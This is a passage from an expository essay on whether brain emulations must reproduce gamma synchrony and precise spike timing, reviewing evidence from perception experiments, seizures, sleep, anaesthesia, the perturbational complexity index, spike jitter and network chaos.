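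The increase in firing lasted longer than the synchrony. In the back of the cortex, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded high-gamma activity that lasted as long as the picture was visible. For about as long, a computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy from the pattern of high-gamma activity across the posterior electrodes. Since high gamma mainly reflects firing, a rate-based emulation could carry this information. Firing rates may still not be sufficient for experience, because information that an observer can extract from the brain need not be part of what the person experiences. But if the neural basis of an experience must last as long as the experience does, firing rates fit these data better than gamma synchrony does.

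### The reply from integrated information theory

Supporters of integrated information theory accepted that the results did not confirm their prediction, but thought gaps in the recordings might explain why. Only 12 of the electrodes inside the skull were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and few of the 12 showed sustained activity. This is a good objection, because neurons in V1 and V2 each respond to a tiny part of the visual field, so 12 electrodes could easily miss the ones that respond to a particular face.

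The supporters also objected to the choice of channels. The original plan was to use only electrodes that stayed active for as long as the picture was shown, but the final analysis also included electrodes with briefer activity, which are less likely to contribute to a lasting experience. The Cogitate Consortium and colleagues had relaxed the rule because there were so few electrodes, and they report similar results when they used only those that stayed active. For MEG, the supporters argued that the method of selecting signals may have mixed active areas with inactive ones. They added that small eye movements, which became more frequent after half a second, may have shifted the picture onto different neurons in V1 and V2 and so made lasting synchrony look brief.

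They also suggested that they had predicted the wrong frequency band, and that the synchrony at 2 to 25 Hz might be what the theory needs. This is less convincing because it changes the prediction after the results were known, the slow synchrony also ended before the picture did, and most of that synchrony came from the evoked response. If they are right, an emulation could reproduce spike timing much less precisely, because slow rhythms tolerate larger timing errors.

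Better recordings could settle some of this. When the results came out in 2025, a related collaboration was repeating the experiment in monkeys, with many more electrodes in V1 and V2 and recordings from single neurons. Single-neuron recordings matter most for deciding how precisely an emulation must time its spikes, because a few hundred neurons could synchronise to within a few milliseconds without visibly affecting a signal that pools the activity of hundreds of thousands.

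The negative result is less damaging to Singer and Melloni's theory than to integrated information theory. Their theory requires only brief synchrony, and the Cogitate paper notes that it does not predict sustained synchrony. The comparison between faces and objects would also have missed a brief increase that was the same for both. Still, if consciousness is long-distance gamma synchrony, we should expect that synchrony to differ at least briefly between seeing a face and seeing an object. The phase measurements found no such difference in the gamma band.

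### Whether gamma synchrony is necessary, sufficient or a marker

Local gamma activity is not sufficient for conscious perception. Invisible words raised gamma power as much as visible ones, and the experiment with degraded pictures shows that awareness can change without a change in gamma power. Gamma activity can also continue in unconscious people. It is harder to judge whether long-distance gamma synchrony is sufficient, because none of these experiments induced it artificially to see whether an experience followed.

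A strong local gamma rhythm isn't necessary either, since people see noise patterns and natural images that produce little or none. Long-distance gamma synchrony might still be necessary, and the experiments on squinting cats remain the best reason to take that possibility seriously. The Cogitate results make it less likely, but they can't exclude synchrony that is brief or confined to small groups of neurons.

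Gamma synchrony is an unreliable marker of conscious perception. It accompanies conscious perception in several experiments, but its frequency, timing and location vary among them, and attention, eye movements and the use of a percept can each produce similar signals. By 2016 Koch, who had proposed the 40 Hz hypothesis with Crick, no longer regarded gamma activity as a marker of consciousness. Slower rhythms may be better markers. Gallotto and colleagues think the alpha rhythm (7 to 13 Hz) may indicate conscious perception or even help to cause it.

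An engineer therefore shouldn't treat the presence or absence of gamma activity in an emulation's simulated EEG as proof of whether it is conscious. The simulated EEG is more useful for checking the emulation's accuracy against recordings from the original brain. If the original brain produced a narrow gamma peak for gratings and none for visual noise, the emulation should do the same. An emulation that produced strong gamma for every picture would be inaccurate, even though it would match the 40 Hz hypothesis better than a human brain does.

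## Checking synchrony against seizures, deep sleep and anaesthesia

The perception experiments compared people who were awake throughout. People lose consciousness almost completely in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and during some seizures, yet in each of these states large parts of the brain can become more synchronised than in waking. This shouldn't happen if synchrony were enough for consciousness. It is less clear whether these states also count against the weaker claim that consciousness needs synchrony, which depends partly on which kind of synchrony persists.

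### Slow waves in deep sleep

When researchers wake people from deep sleep early in the night, they often report that nothing was going through their minds, even though the cortex remains active. Tononi and Koch (2008), in *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, describe how cortical neurons alternate between an up state and a down state once a second or less often. In the up state, they fire at waking rates for around a second, often with a gamma rhythm. As the up state continues, potassium flows out of the cells and their synapses weaken, until they drop into the down state and synaptic activity stops for a tenth of a second or more. Connections within the cortex keep distant areas roughly in step, which produces the large EEG waves of deep sleep.

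The cortex can produce the slow rhythm of deep sleep without the thalamus. *Slow Wave Sleep Is a Promising Intervention Target for Alzheimer's Disease* (2020) reviews experiments in which the rhythm appeared in slices and isolated slabs of cortex, but not in the thalamus of animals without a cortex.

Slow waves create synchrony without precise timing. Suppose two neurons each fire 10 times a second in the up state, independently of each other, and both fall silent for the same fifth of the time. Each averages 8 spikes a second. At that rate, chance would put spikes from both neurons in the same 5 ms window about 0.32 times a second. It actually happens 0.4 times a second, a quarter more often, because all their spikes fall in the same four-fifths of the time. The neurons are synchronised by the usual definition, although neither affects exactly when the other fires.

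### Absence seizures

In an absence seizure, a child stops what they are doing and stares blankly for a few seconds. The EEG shows a spike-and-wave discharge, a sharp deflection followed by a slower wave, repeating about three times a second. Here "spike" refers to the sharp EEG deflection, which comes from large numbers of neurons firing together. During the wave, most of them are silent.

*Interpretable Machine Learning Identifies an Emergent Absence Seizure Mechanism* (2026) describes a loop that could produce this alternation. A burst of cortical activity excites the reticular nucleus, a group of inhibitory cells in the thalamus, which then inhibits the thalamic neurons that project to the cortex. The inhibited neurons fire in rebound, exciting the cortex and starting the next cycle. According to *Clinical and experimental insight into pathophysiology, comorbidity and therapy of absence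 seizures* (2020), the cortex has the key role in starting the seizure and setting its frequency.

Dulko, Kilianski and colleagues (2026), in *Midline thalamic neurons show early hypersynchrony during absence seizures in mouse models*, found that synchrony can build up in parts of the thalamus as much as half a second before the seizure discharge appears at the surface of the cortex. They recorded about 2,000 neurons in 26 brain structures. During seizures, firing became more correlated between every pair of structures they compared in one of the two mouse strains, while average firing rates barely changed. It would therefore have been hard to tell from average rates alone that the mice were having a seizure.

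McCafferty, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Decreased but diverse activity of cortical and thalamic neurons in consciousness-impairing rodent absence seizures*, trained 14 rats to respond to a tone for sugar water. The rats responded 88% of the time between seizures and 0.4% of the time during them. Cortical neurons fired more rhythmically during seizures, but their firing rate fell from 4.5 to 3.5 spikes a second, and the rate in the thalamus fell from 13.2 to 9.1. This drop in firing could explain some of the impairment, but probably not all of it, since the mice also stopped moving during seizures without any significant overall drop in firing.

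Unresponsive animals may still have experiences. Tononi and Koch note that some people keep tapping or counting through an absence seizure. In 5% of seizures, McCafferty and colleagues' rats licked for a reward at least once, and these seizures had weaker EEG discharges than the rest. The synchrony in the mice was also coarse compared with gamma binding. Dulko and colleagues grouped spikes into windows of 25 ms within a structure and 50 ms between structures, so two spikes a whole gamma cycle apart could count as coincident.

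A convulsive seizure is a harder case for the binding theory because the person loses consciousness while neurons fire intensely and synchronously. This firing occurs in the seizure's first phase, when the muscles stiffen and the EEG shows fast activity. Tononi and Koch argue that if synchrony binds features into conscious experience, such hypersynchrony, in which large parts of the brain do nearly the same thing at once, should produce the most binding.

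### Temporal lobe seizures

Some seizures that begin in the temporal lobe impair awareness and others don't, so researchers can compare the two. In 2009 Arthuis and colleagues recorded from the cortex and deeper structures of 12 patients and measured how well the signal in one region predicted the signal in another. Seizures that took away consciousness increased synchrony between distant regions, including the thalamus and parietal cortex, and the loss was deeper when synchrony between thalamus and cortex was stronger. Arthuis and colleagues suggested that the excess synchrony overloads these regions and stops them from processing incoming information.

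If they are right, signals should also become less varied as awareness fades. El Youssef, Jegou and colleagues (2022), in *Consciousness alteration in focal epilepsy is related to loss of signal complexity*, tested this in 36 seizures from 16 patients. They used permutation entropy, which is low when a signal keeps repeating the same short patterns of rises and falls. Entropy hardly changed in the nine seizures that spared awareness, but it fell in many regions on both sides of the brain in the 20 that severely impaired it. A single entropy cut-off separated these two groups perfectly, although the researchers had chosen it using the same seizures.

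Awareness fades while long-distance synchrony rises, but neither result shows that the synchrony causes the loss. *Slow and fast cortical cholinergic arousal is reduced in a mouse model* (2024) presents another explanation, in which the seizure cuts off signals from the arousal systems below the cortex. The frontal and parietal cortex then falls into slow waves at 1 to 2 Hz, much as in deep sleep. These waves could make distant signals both more alike and less varied, and the extra synchrony would then be a symptom.

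### Gamma without consciousness

Defenders of synchrony can reasonably answer much of this by distinguishing global synchrony from selective synchrony. Slow waves and absence seizures make nearly all the neurons in a region active together and then silent together. In the synchrony that Singer describes, certain neurons fire within milliseconds of one another while their neighbours do not. Global synchrony can't label a group of neurons, because it doesn't distinguish that group from any other. On this view, consciousness fades because slow, global synchrony has replaced fast, selective synchrony. If so, long-distance gamma synchrony should fall in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

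Some recordings fit this prediction. *Human Gamma Oscillations during Slow Wave Sleep* (Valderrama, Crépon and colleagues, 2012) reports recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 20 people with epilepsy. In the eight whose sleep was compared with waking, bursts of gamma were more frequent in deep sleep than in waking or REM sleep at 79% of the recording sites, but the bursts were coherent only over short distances. In *Reduction in cortical gamma synchrony during depolarized state of slow wave activity in mice* (Hwang, McNally and Choi, 2013), ten mice received ketamine and xylazine, which produce slow waves like those of sleep. In the active half of each slow wave, gamma power was at least as high as in waking, but phase locking between the motor and touch areas was weaker. However, the waking mice were walking on a treadmill, which may have required unusually high coordination between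 those two areas.

Other recordings contradict the prediction. Bourdillon, Hermann and colleagues (2020), in *Brain-scale cortico-cortical functional connectivity in the delta-theta band*, recorded from electrodes across the brains of 12 people with epilepsy. In every patient, coupling at 32 to 80 Hz was higher in deep sleep than in waking or REM sleep. They also recorded seven of the patients under deep propofol anaesthesia, and this coupling rose in more than 90% of electrode pairs. Yanagawa, Chao and colleagues (2013), in *Large-Scale Information Flow in Conscious and Unconscious States*, recorded from the surface of the cortex in four monkeys and trained a computer to tell waking from anaesthesia by how well activity in one place predicted later activity in another. Interactions at 12 to 32 Hz indicated waking, while those at 34 to 100 Hz indicated anaesthesia. The pattern was similar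 when they added propofol and natural sleep in two of the monkeys.

The results conflict partly because these studies measured different things. Hwang and colleagues measured phase locking. Bourdillon and colleagues mainly measured whether short patterns of rises and falls in one signal went with particular patterns in another. They repeated the analysis with phase locking, but the agreement they emphasise is at 2 to 5 Hz, not in the gamma band. Yanagawa and colleagues measured how well activity in one area predicted activity in another, which can improve without the phase relation between the areas becoming steadier. Valderrama and colleagues counted bursts that stood out from the background, a method that may miss steady waking gamma.

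The anaesthetics propofol and xenon produce a state like deep sleep, according to *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025), but someone on ketamine can be unresponsive and still have experiences, as in a dream. Results from ketamine are therefore weaker evidence about unconsciousness than results from propofol.

The propofol result weakens the defenders' reply most, because it shows fast coupling over long distances in deeply unconscious people. Seizures also weaken it, since El Youssef and colleagues cite studies that link altered consciousness to hypersynchrony in the beta and gamma ranges. Slow coupling, meanwhile, does not always indicate reduced consciousness. At 2 to 5 Hz, Bourdillon and colleagues found stronger coupling in waking than in deep sleep in 10 of the 12 patients, and than under propofol in all seven. The same measure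 was slightly higher in minimally conscious patients than in vegetative ones. Given one patient of each kind, it would correctly identify the minimally conscious one 62% of the time.

So the defenders can still appeal to selectivity, though not to speed, because gamma coupling that increases across more than 90% of electrode pairs is fast but not selective. A theory of consciousness that relies on selectivity, however, has to specify how varied the synchrony must be, which brings it close to the dynamic core hypothesis.

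### What the argument proves

A single case of synchrony without consciousness shows that synchrony is not sufficient for consciousness. Deep sleep and seizures show this for widespread synchrony in general. The propofol recordings probably show it for long-distance gamma coupling too, though less securely because of how Bourdillon and colleagues measured the coupling.

Only a conscious brain without synchrony would refute the claim that synchrony is necessary for consciousness. A seizure can't refute it, however synchronised it is, because the person isn't conscious.

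REM sleep is one possible test case, since people who wake from it nearly always report dreams. Llinás and Ribary found strong 40 Hz coherence in REM sleep in 1993, but *EEG 40 Hz Coherence Decreases in REM Sleep and Ketamine Model of Psychosis* (Castro-Zaballa, Cavelli and colleagues, 2019) reports a decrease. *Power and Coherence in the EEG of the Rat* (2020) also reports lower coherence in REM sleep than in waking, at high gamma frequencies and above. By contrast, a 2016 study measured synchrony across the whole scalp and reported that it was highest in REM sleep (*Global field synchronization reveals rapid eye movement sleep as most synchronized brain state*).

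An experiment on anaesthetised rats is more direct. *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* (2020) reports that sevoflurane lowered gamma coherence between cortical areas. The researchers then put carbachol, a drug that mimics acetylcholine, into the prefrontal cortex while still giving the anaesthetic. All 11 rats righted themselves or tried to, and four moved about freely. Their gamma coherence stayed as low as it had been under sevoflurane alone.

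If the rats were conscious, consciousness doesn't need gamma coherence at the waking level. It might still need some, because coherence was reduced, not absent, and electrodes of this kind can miss synchrony in small groups of neurons. Tononi and Koch conclude that there can be synchrony without consciousness, but perhaps not the reverse, at least in mammals. They also think synchrony is inevitable in a brain with so many connections. If so, every working mammalian brain has it, and a rate-based emulation would be the first real test of whether consciousness needs synchrony.

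### The perturbational complexity index

All these measures describe activity that the brain produces by itself. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) instead measures how the brain responds to a push, in five steps:

1. A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse, which makes neurons in the cortex beneath it fire.
2. EEG electrodes record the response across the scalp, and a computer estimates which parts of the cortex produced it.
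3. A statistical test separates the response from background activity. The result is a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, containing 1 where there was a significant response and 0 elsewhere.
4. A compression algorithm reads through the table and starts a new piece whenever it meets a sequence that it hasn't already seen. A row of sixteen 1s takes two pieces and sixteen alternating digits take three, while 0001101001000101 takes six.
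5. The number of pieces is divided by roughly the number that a random table with the same share of 1s would need.

*Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026) notes that researchers usually stimulate several sites and keep the highest value. The third step is essential because random noise is hard to compress and would otherwise get a very high score.

In waking, a pulse sets off changing activity in one area after another for up to 300 ms. The table is full and varied, so PCI is high. Tononi and Koch describe two ways the response can fail in deep sleep. A pulse to the side of the cortex produces a response that lacks integration. It stays where it began and ends within 150 ms, leaving a table that is mostly zeros and compresses well. A pulse near the midline can instead trigger a slow wave that travels through much of the cortex and is nearly the same each time. That table has plenty of 1s,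 but they are repetitive rather than varied, so it also compresses well.

PCI thus checks for roughly the two properties that neural complexity was meant to combine, without examining every subset of the brain. On its scale from 0 to 1, deep sleep and deep anaesthesia score lower than waking. According to Bourdillon and colleagues, REM sleep scores as high as waking, although *Global field synchronization* describes the response in REM sleep as more localised. *Revolutionizing treatment for disorders of consciousness* (2024) reports that, in a study of 81 patients with severe brain injuries, PCI detected 94% of those who were minimally conscious. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026) concludes that PCI's sensitivity doesn't depend on the background EEG, so it can detect consciousness that the ordinary EEG might not reveal.

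*A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* (2025) reports PCI for a simulated brain, using 60 simulations each of waking, deep sleep and two kinds of anaesthesia. PCI was lower in the simulated unconscious states. To simulate one of the anaesthetics, the researchers lengthened the decay of inhibition from 5 to 7 ms and made neurons tire more after firing. Small errors in an emulation's settings might likewise push it out of a waking state, even if every connection were correct.

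### Setting an upper limit

A test that checked only for enough synchrony would pass an emulation that was having a permanent seizure. Checking average firing rates might also miss the seizure, as the mice show. An emulation that is meant to be awake therefore needs both a minimum and a maximum level of synchrony, and the obvious way to set them is from recordings of the original brain while awake.

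Synchrony can be too high in one frequency band and too low in another, so the engineer should set limits for each band, and separately for nearby and distant neurons. The number of synchronised pairs also matters. If gamma coupling increased between nearly all areas at once, as it did under propofol, there would be reason for concern even if each pair looked healthy by itself. Excess synchrony might come from connections that are too strong, inhibition that lasts too long, or a simulator that forces spikes onto the same time steps.

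The emulation would also have to pass a test of differentiation. An engineer could stimulate one group of emulated neurons at a time and calculate PCI from the simulated EEG, or from the spikes themselves, as some researchers do in animals. If the score were far below the original brain's waking score, the table of responses would help to find the fault. A response that dies out nearby suggests weak or badly timed long connections, and one that spreads everywhere in the same form suggests too much synchrony. A normal score would suggest that the large-scale dynamics are right, but PCI based on EEG is too coarse to show that spikes are accurate to the millisecond. A normal score also wouldn't prove that the emulation was conscious. The simulated waking brain scored higher than the simulated sleeping one, but few people would conclude that it was having experiences.

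## Setting a timing tolerance from spike jitter and chaos

According to several of the theories discussed so far, consciousness requires certain neurons to fire within a few milliseconds of one another. An engineer has to turn this requirement into a tolerance, a limit on how far an emulated spike may stray from its correct time. The brain's own precision is a natural starting point. When a neuron receives the same input repeatedly, its spike times vary slightly, and the standard deviation of a spike's time across repetitions is called spike jitter. People are conscious despite this jitter, so an emulation should not need to be much more precise than a brain.

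### Jitter in slices and in living cortex

Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, measured jitter in slices of rat cortex. They blocked the synapses with drugs and injected current directly into the cell body, so they tested only the step that turns current into spikes. When they injected a steady current for 0.9 seconds, jitter grew from 0.62 ms at the first spike to 31 ms at the last, because each interval between spikes varied a little and the errors added up.

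The neurons fired much more precisely when the current fluctuated rapidly, as it does in a living brain. Given the same fluctuating current 20 to 25 times, they fired in nearly the same pattern from beginning to end. Jitter was below 1 ms at best and between 1 and 2 ms in most responses. A sharp rise in current makes a neuron fire at almost the same moment whatever it did before, so timing errors stop accumulating. Slower fluctuations produced less precise spikes. The jitter figures exclude occasional larger failures, in which a spike appeared, disappeared or moved by tens of milliseconds.

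Neurons in living animals can also be precise, at least when their input changes quickly. Bair and Koch (1996), in *Temporal Precision of Spike Trains in Extrastriate Cortex*, found that neurons in area MT of monkeys fired with a precision of a few milliseconds when motion was unpredictable, but not when a pattern moved rigidly. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, found that when mice felt objects with their whiskers, more than 70% of the spikes came in periods of only milliseconds after a whisker touched something.

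Much of the jitter arises while a neuron is adding up its inputs. *Synaptic Basis for the Generation of Response Variation in Auditory Cortex* reports that in one neuron that responded to a tone, input began to arrive after 11 ms, with a jitter of 0.32 ms, and the neuron spiked about 4 ms later, with a jitter of 1.93 ms. The paper reports the same pattern across 13 neurons.

Measurements like these may overstate the jitter that matters for synchrony, because they time each spike from the start of the stimulus. *Multiple Spike Time Patterns Occur at Bifurcation Points of Membrane Potential Dynamics* points out that background activity in the cortex can make spikes less precise by this standard. But two neurons stay synchronised if the background activity delays them equally. Suppose each neuron has a jitter of 5 ms relative to a sound, and 4 ms of it is shared. The squares of independent jitters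 add, so the jitter that each neuron doesn't share is only 3 ms (5² = 4² + 3²).

### Unreliable synapses

The experiments on slices bypassed transmitter release, the noisiest step in signalling. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) reports that at a single synapse between two large layer 5 cells, a spike releases transmitter about 50% of the time in slices but only about 10% of the time in the living brain. Most connected cells share several synapses, which makes transmission more reliable. With five synapses that each work 10% of the time, at least one releases transmitter for 41% of spikes.

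*The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision* uses a detailed model of a hippocampal neuron to estimate how much jitter noise causes. Random neurotransmitter release produced an average jitter of 2.5 ms, while the random opening of ion channels produced no more than about 0.15 ms. With all noise sources on, jitter averaged about 3 ms. It fell to 0.2 ms when the neuron's voltage was rising steeply and reached 10 ms when the voltage changed slowly. Real synapses may cause less jitter than those in the model. Brette cites an experiment in which a cortical cell responded reliably when researchers used light to stimulate the neurons that feed it.

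A jitter of 1 to 3 ms is therefore a reasonable estimate for a cortical neuron with strong, fast-changing input, but jitter also depends on how synchronised the inputs are. Synchronised inputs make the voltage rise steeply, which makes the next spike precise, so an emulation that loses synchrony at one stage may produce more jitter at the next. If the emulation's synapses never fail, it may instead have too little jitter, and its neurons may synchronise more tightly than the original's did.

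### How much jitter a rhythm survives

Jitter weakens a neuron's phase locking to a rhythm much as a variable lag weakens the locking between two brain areas. A jitter with standard deviation s shifts each spike's phase by a random angle with a standard deviation of 2πfs, where f is the rhythm's frequency. If the jitter follows a normal distribution and is independent from spike to spike, it multiplies the phase-locking value by

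exp(−2π²f²s²)

with f in cycles per second and s in seconds.

| Added jitter | Phase locking left at 5 Hz | At 40 Hz | At 70 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | more than 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 2 ms | more than 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 3 ms | more than 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 5 ms | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 10 ms | 0.95 | 0.04 | less than 0.01 |

These numbers are fractions of the original phase locking. If a neuron's locking to a 40 Hz rhythm is 0.6, an extra 5 ms of jitter reduces it to 0.27. Averaging over a thousand neurons with this added jitter would produce a smooth 40 Hz rhythm, but its amplitude would still be less than half the original.

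When two neurons jitter independently, each one's jitter weakens the phase locking between them, so the factor is squared. With 5 ms of jitter in each, only 0.21 of their 40 Hz phase locking remains. *A temporal integration mechanism enhances frequency selectivity of broadband inputs* measures jitter on the same principle. It compares a neuron's spikes on two trials and fits the time differences with a bell curve that has twice the variance of the jitter on either trial.

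The formula can also be used to find how much jitter is tolerable for a chosen level of phase locking. To keep 90% of the phase locking between two neurons, each may have up to 1.3 ms of added jitter at 40 Hz, or 0.7 ms at 70 Hz. To keep half of it, the limits are 3.3 ms and 1.9 ms. If consciousness depends instead on the 2 to 8 Hz rhythm that Fang and colleagues recorded in the human thalamus, each neuron could have more than 6 ms of added jitter and the pair would still keep 90% of its phase locking. None of the theories specifies how much phase locking consciousness needs, so 90% is a cautious choice.

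These limits apply to errors added to the brain's natural jitter, which the emulation should reproduce. If the natural jitter is 2 ms and the emulation adds an independent error of 1 ms, the total is only 2.2 ms. Natural jitter also limits how much synchrony consciousness could plausibly require. If two neurons each have 3 ms of private jitter, their phase locking at 70 Hz cannot exceed 0.18, so consciousness can't depend on those neurons locking more tightly than that.

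In Singer's version of the binding hypothesis, brief coincidences matter more than a steady rhythm. Suppose two neurons in the original brain fire at exactly the same moment. If the emulation adds 1 ms of jitter to each, 84% of their paired spikes will still fall within 2 ms of each other. This drops to 52% with 2 ms of jitter and 22% with 5 ms. About 1 ms of added jitter is therefore a sensible limit for either version of gamma synchrony.

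Phase locking alone is not a complete test, because it does not detect a constant error, such as a wrong delay on a fibre, and because a receiving neuron may be more sensitive to jitter than the formula suggests. In the earlier example of a leaky neuron, a volley of 25 spikes starts to miss the threshold at about half a millisecond of jitter, even though 99% of the 40 Hz phase locking remains. A volley of 50 spikes could have more than 3 ms of jitter before it starts to miss. An engineer would therefore also need to check how the target neurons respond.

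### What one extra spike does

A tolerance of 1 ms will not keep an emulation's spikes in line with the original's for long, because cortical networks amplify small differences. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) estimates that in the cortex of living rats, one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 more among the neurons it connects to. If each of those had a similar effect, the next step would produce nearly 800 extra spikes.

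London and colleagues concluded that, with so much amplified noise, the brain can compute reliably only by using firing rates or very large, fast rises in voltage, such as those a synchronised volley produces. Such rises were very rare in their recordings, so they favoured firing rates. This is evidence against the cortex constantly relying on precise volleys. It doesn't exclude occasional volleys, and a theory such as Singer and Melloni's needs synchrony only in brief episodes.

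Researchers can run a computer model twice with a single difference to see what happens next. Izhikevich and Edelman (2008), in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, simulated a million neurons with almost half a billion synapses. They took the long-distance wiring from a scan of a human brain, the local circuits from cats and the firing patterns from rats. After an hour of simulated time, half of it with random input to the synapses, the model could stay active without noise or outside input.

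Izhikevich and Edelman then repeated a run with one extra spike in one neuron of the frontal cortex. The two runs looked alike at first, but the difference spread until it had changed the activity of every neuron. The total electrical activity took 400 ms on average to diverge by one standard deviation. Removing a spike had the same effect, and the neuron's type and location made no significant difference. The review *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* lists this extreme sensitivity among the model's shortcomings, but the recordings from rats suggest that real cortex is sensitive too.

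With realistic noise, the divergence is much faster. Nolte and colleagues built a more detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons. They saved its complete state, then restarted it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 ms, the difference between the neurons' voltages in the two runs was more than half as large as the difference between unrelated runs. Random failures and releases at the synapses accounted for nearly all of this divergence. A network seven times larger diverged at almost the same speed.

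Nolte and colleagues also switched off the noise and gave every neuron a tiny pulse of current. This shifted the spike times of only about 100 neurons, mostly by less than 0.05 ms. The first extra or missing spike typically came about a quarter of a second later, and the runs with and without the pulse eventually became as different as if the noise had been on. An emulation would have errors of this size from many sources, including rounding spike times to the simulator's time steps.

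### The argument from chaos

These results support the argument that exact timing fidelity is neither attainable nor necessary. It is unattainable because no scan can capture a brain's state perfectly, and any error will eventually change every spike. Greater precision would delay this only briefly. If errors grow tenfold every 50 ms, a scan a thousand times more accurate will delay the divergence by only 150 ms. Even a perfect scan would not reveal which synapses will fail next.

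An emulation doesn't need to reproduce exact spike timing, because consciousness can't depend on one particular sequence of spikes. Synapses release transmitter at random all the time, and any of these events could start a divergence like the one in Izhikevich and Edelman's model. Half a second later, the brain's spikes are quite different from what they would otherwise have been, but the person is still conscious.

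This conclusion doesn't depend much on how chaotic the brain is. In another test, Nolte and colleagues fed each neuron a recording of its usual input, so that the network could not amplify differences. The voltages still diverged quickly, though not as far, because the synapses kept failing at random.

But a brain can stay conscious and still have a different experience. Izhikevich and Edelman give two interpretations of their result. Individual spikes may be too volatile to matter, so that only statistical patterns count, or every spike may help determine what the brain does next. In support of the second, they cite experiments in which people felt the stimulation of a single touch fibre and rats responded to the stimulation of a single neuron. One stray spike might therefore lead someone to a different thought. By Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, though, that thought would not be an error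 in an emulation if the original brain could have had it too.

The argument does not apply to statistical timing fidelity. An extra spike changes what the brain does next, but the neurons, connections and delays stay the same. Inhibitory cells still confine firing to a narrow part of each gamma cycle, so neurons that tended to fire together still do, though at different moments. Adding 5 ms of jitter to every spike, by contrast, removes more than half of the 40 Hz phase locking for as long as the emulation runs. Brains recover from stray spikes all the time, but that does not show whether someone could remain conscious with that much less synchrony.

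Brette makes a similar point with the weather, which is also chaotic. Forecasters can't predict it more than about 15 days ahead, but rain still often follows a sharp fall in air pressure. A model that picked each day's pressure and rainfall at random from old records would have the right averages but lose this connection. Similarly, an emulation whose neurons fired randomly at the right rates would lose the relations between their spikes. The theories based on coincidences require these relations to hold only for as long as a neuron adds up its inputs, a few tens of milliseconds at most.

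Brette goes further and argues that chaos counts against rate-based models in general. This seems too strong. The molecules of a gas also move chaotically, but temperature and pressure predict the behaviour of the gas very well. The presence of chaos doesn't tell us whether averages work equally well for a brain, because that depends on how its neurons interact.

An engineer who aims for statistical fidelity still has to reproduce synchrony as one of the statistics. Rouatbi, Muzy and Syriani (2026), in *Towards a faithful stochastic model for brain digital twins*, propose a brain model in which neurons fire partly at random, and compare it with simpler ones. In one of the simplest, each neuron fires at random at a fixed average rate. These neurons synchronise only by chance unless the designer links them, for example by drawing the spikes of several neurons from a shared source. In the model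 the researchers propose, one neuron's spike can trigger another's.

### Reliable spikes in a chaotic network

Chaos also disrupts spike timing less than the single-spike experiments suggest, because the networks in those experiments had no outside input to steady them. Lajoie, Lin and Shea-Brown (2012), in *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive*, simulated 1,000 neurons that each received a different fluctuating signal. They repeated the same set of signals many times, starting the network from a different state each time.

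With weak signals, the network settled into the same activity in every run, and every spike recurred. With stronger signals, Lajoie and colleagues measured how fast small differences grew and found that the network was chaotic. Even then, there were many moments when a neuron fired at the same time in all 30 runs. Only a few neurons contribute much to the instability at any moment, and which ones do changes over time. Two runs therefore always differ somewhere, but any given neuron often passes through nearly the same state in both.

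The reliable spikes depended on coordination between neurons as well as on the external signals. Lajoie and colleagues gave a test neuron its usual signal, but took each of its inputs from other neurons from a different run. Each input still responded correctly to the signals, but any further coordination between the inputs was lost. At moderate signal strengths, this made the test neuron's spikes about 1.5 times as unreliable. Replacing the inputs with random spikes at the right rates made them twice as unreliable. Even in a chaotic network, then, neurons coordinate their spikes in ways that firing rates don't capture, and this coordination affects when other neurons fire.

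Lajoie and colleagues left out noise that varies from run to run, but Nolte and colleagues found reliable spikes with such noise included. They fed their model spikes recorded from the thalamus of rats whose whiskers were moving. The thalamic fibres made up only 7% of the connections to layer 4 and a smaller share in the deeper layers. Some neurons still fired at the same times in every run, with millisecond precision, even though the voltages across the network diverged as fast as before. Most neurons lost much of this reliability when the researchers kept the thalamic input but replaced the input from other cortical neurons with recordings of spontaneous activity. The connections that amplify noise therefore also help to spread a reliable response. A living brain would probably be less reliable than the model, because its thalamus would not send identical spikes each time.

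Reproducing exact spike times still isn't a sensible goal for the whole brain, since only some neurons fired precisely, and only at certain moments. But an emulation should reproduce that precision where it occurs. If a neuron in the original brain fires at the same delay, to within 1 or 2 ms, each time a whisker touches an object, its emulated counterpart should do so too.

An engineer could test this by presenting the same stimulus many times to the brain and to the emulation. *Texture is encoded in precise temporal spiking patterns in primate somatosensory cortex* describes a suitable way to measure the jitter. The researchers calculated how much a neuron's responses differed between repetitions, then made artificial responses with known amounts of jitter and looked for the closest match. For example, if the real responses differed by 15 units, and the artificial ones differed by 13 units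 with 1 ms of jitter and 21 units with 2 ms, they put the neuron's precision at 1.5 ms. Spontaneous activity has no stimulus to line the spikes up with, so the engineer would have to compare phase locking and the number of coincidences instead.

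## Choosing between rate, mean-field and spiking models

Rate units and mean-field models have no spikes, so a limit of about 1 ms on added jitter applies only to spiking emulations. Mean-field models need much less computation, because a few equations can replace thousands of neurons. Some models without spikes can still produce a gamma rhythm, so the choice depends on which features of synchrony a theory of consciousness requires and whether those features remain after averaging.

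### A population rhythm without spikes

In 1972 Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan published equations that describe a patch of cortex with just two quantities: the share of its excitatory neurons that are active (E) and the share of its inhibitory neurons that are active (I). Cowan, Neuman and van Drongelen (2016), in *Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics*, give them in this form:

τ dE/dt = −E + (1 − rE) f_E(w_EE E − w_EI I + h_E)

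τ dI/dt = −I + (1 − rI) f_I(w_IE E − w_II I + h_I)

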